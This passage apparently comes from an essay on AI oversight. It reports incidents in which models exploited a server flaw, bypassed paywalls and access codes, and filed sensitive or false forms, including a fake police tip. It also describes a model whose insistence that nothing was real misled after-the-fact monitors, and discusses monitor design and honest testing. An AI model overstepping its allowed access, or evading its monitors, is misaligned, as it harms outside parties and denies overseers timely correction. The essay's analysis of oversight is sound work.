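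Smaller incidents can also take months to come to light. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access code, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. *Fortune* reported that in one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

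Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and it went unnoticed for two months because nobody was looking at the right transcript. It didn't need to outwit anybody. Wiener's warning about overseers who learn too late fits this case better than theories about superior intelligence. Anthropic rates the effect of all these actions as minimal, but a two-month delay would matter a great deal if a model had done something irreversible.

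Monitoring a model as it works catches incidents sooner. Anthropic replayed its incidents to monitors it has built since, and those that can block an action in real time caught the incidents reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's insistence that nothing was real misled them too, but they caught the others. AISI is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and it now requires a reason for giving an agent any internet access.

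Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 could misbehave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution. Arbital predicted that overseers would fail to imagine some possibilities in rich domains, and Anthropic fixed this gap only after the model's behavior had exposed it. AI control researchers design procedures for getting useful work from models they don't trust, and these generally combine several safeguards so that one such gap doesn't make the whole procedure fail.

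### The cost of lying to models

Every staged test is a small deception. Models learn about these tests from their training text, which now includes papers on how developers test models and companies' accounts of their own tests. A model trained on these has good reason to doubt what its overseers tell it.

Such doubt is harmless as long as the model responds by behaving well, but it becomes dangerous when the overseer urgently needs the model to believe something true. In the July incident, it would have helped if a message saying that the maintainer was a real person had been enough to stop the attack. In the reruns, similar information in the model's own summary was not enough. That may have had little to do with distrust, since Mythos 5 seems to have been looking for reasons to continue. But developers who regularly tell models false things about their surroundings make doubt a more plausible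 excuse, and even an honest model would have trouble knowing when to believe them.

Distrust would also make it harder to bargain with a model. Some researchers hope that a model with its own goals might reveal them if its developers promise, for example, to give some weight to what it wants. Schelling's buyer could make a binding bet because a court would enforce it. A model has no court to go to, so it can judge the promise only by its developers' record of telling the truth.

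Anthropic says in its 2026 constitution for Claude that it cares about being honest with the model but has to balance this against testing it in artificial scenarios. Lukas Finnveden suggested a compromise in *Being honest with AIs* (2025). Developers could reserve a special phrase for statements they promise are true, never use it in a deceptive test, and make sure models know about this policy. They would have to prevent outsiders from misusing the phrase, for example journalists trying to fool a model with a forged document. They would also have to give up any test in which they falsely use the phrase to assure a model that a situation is real, which may be the test they most want to run.
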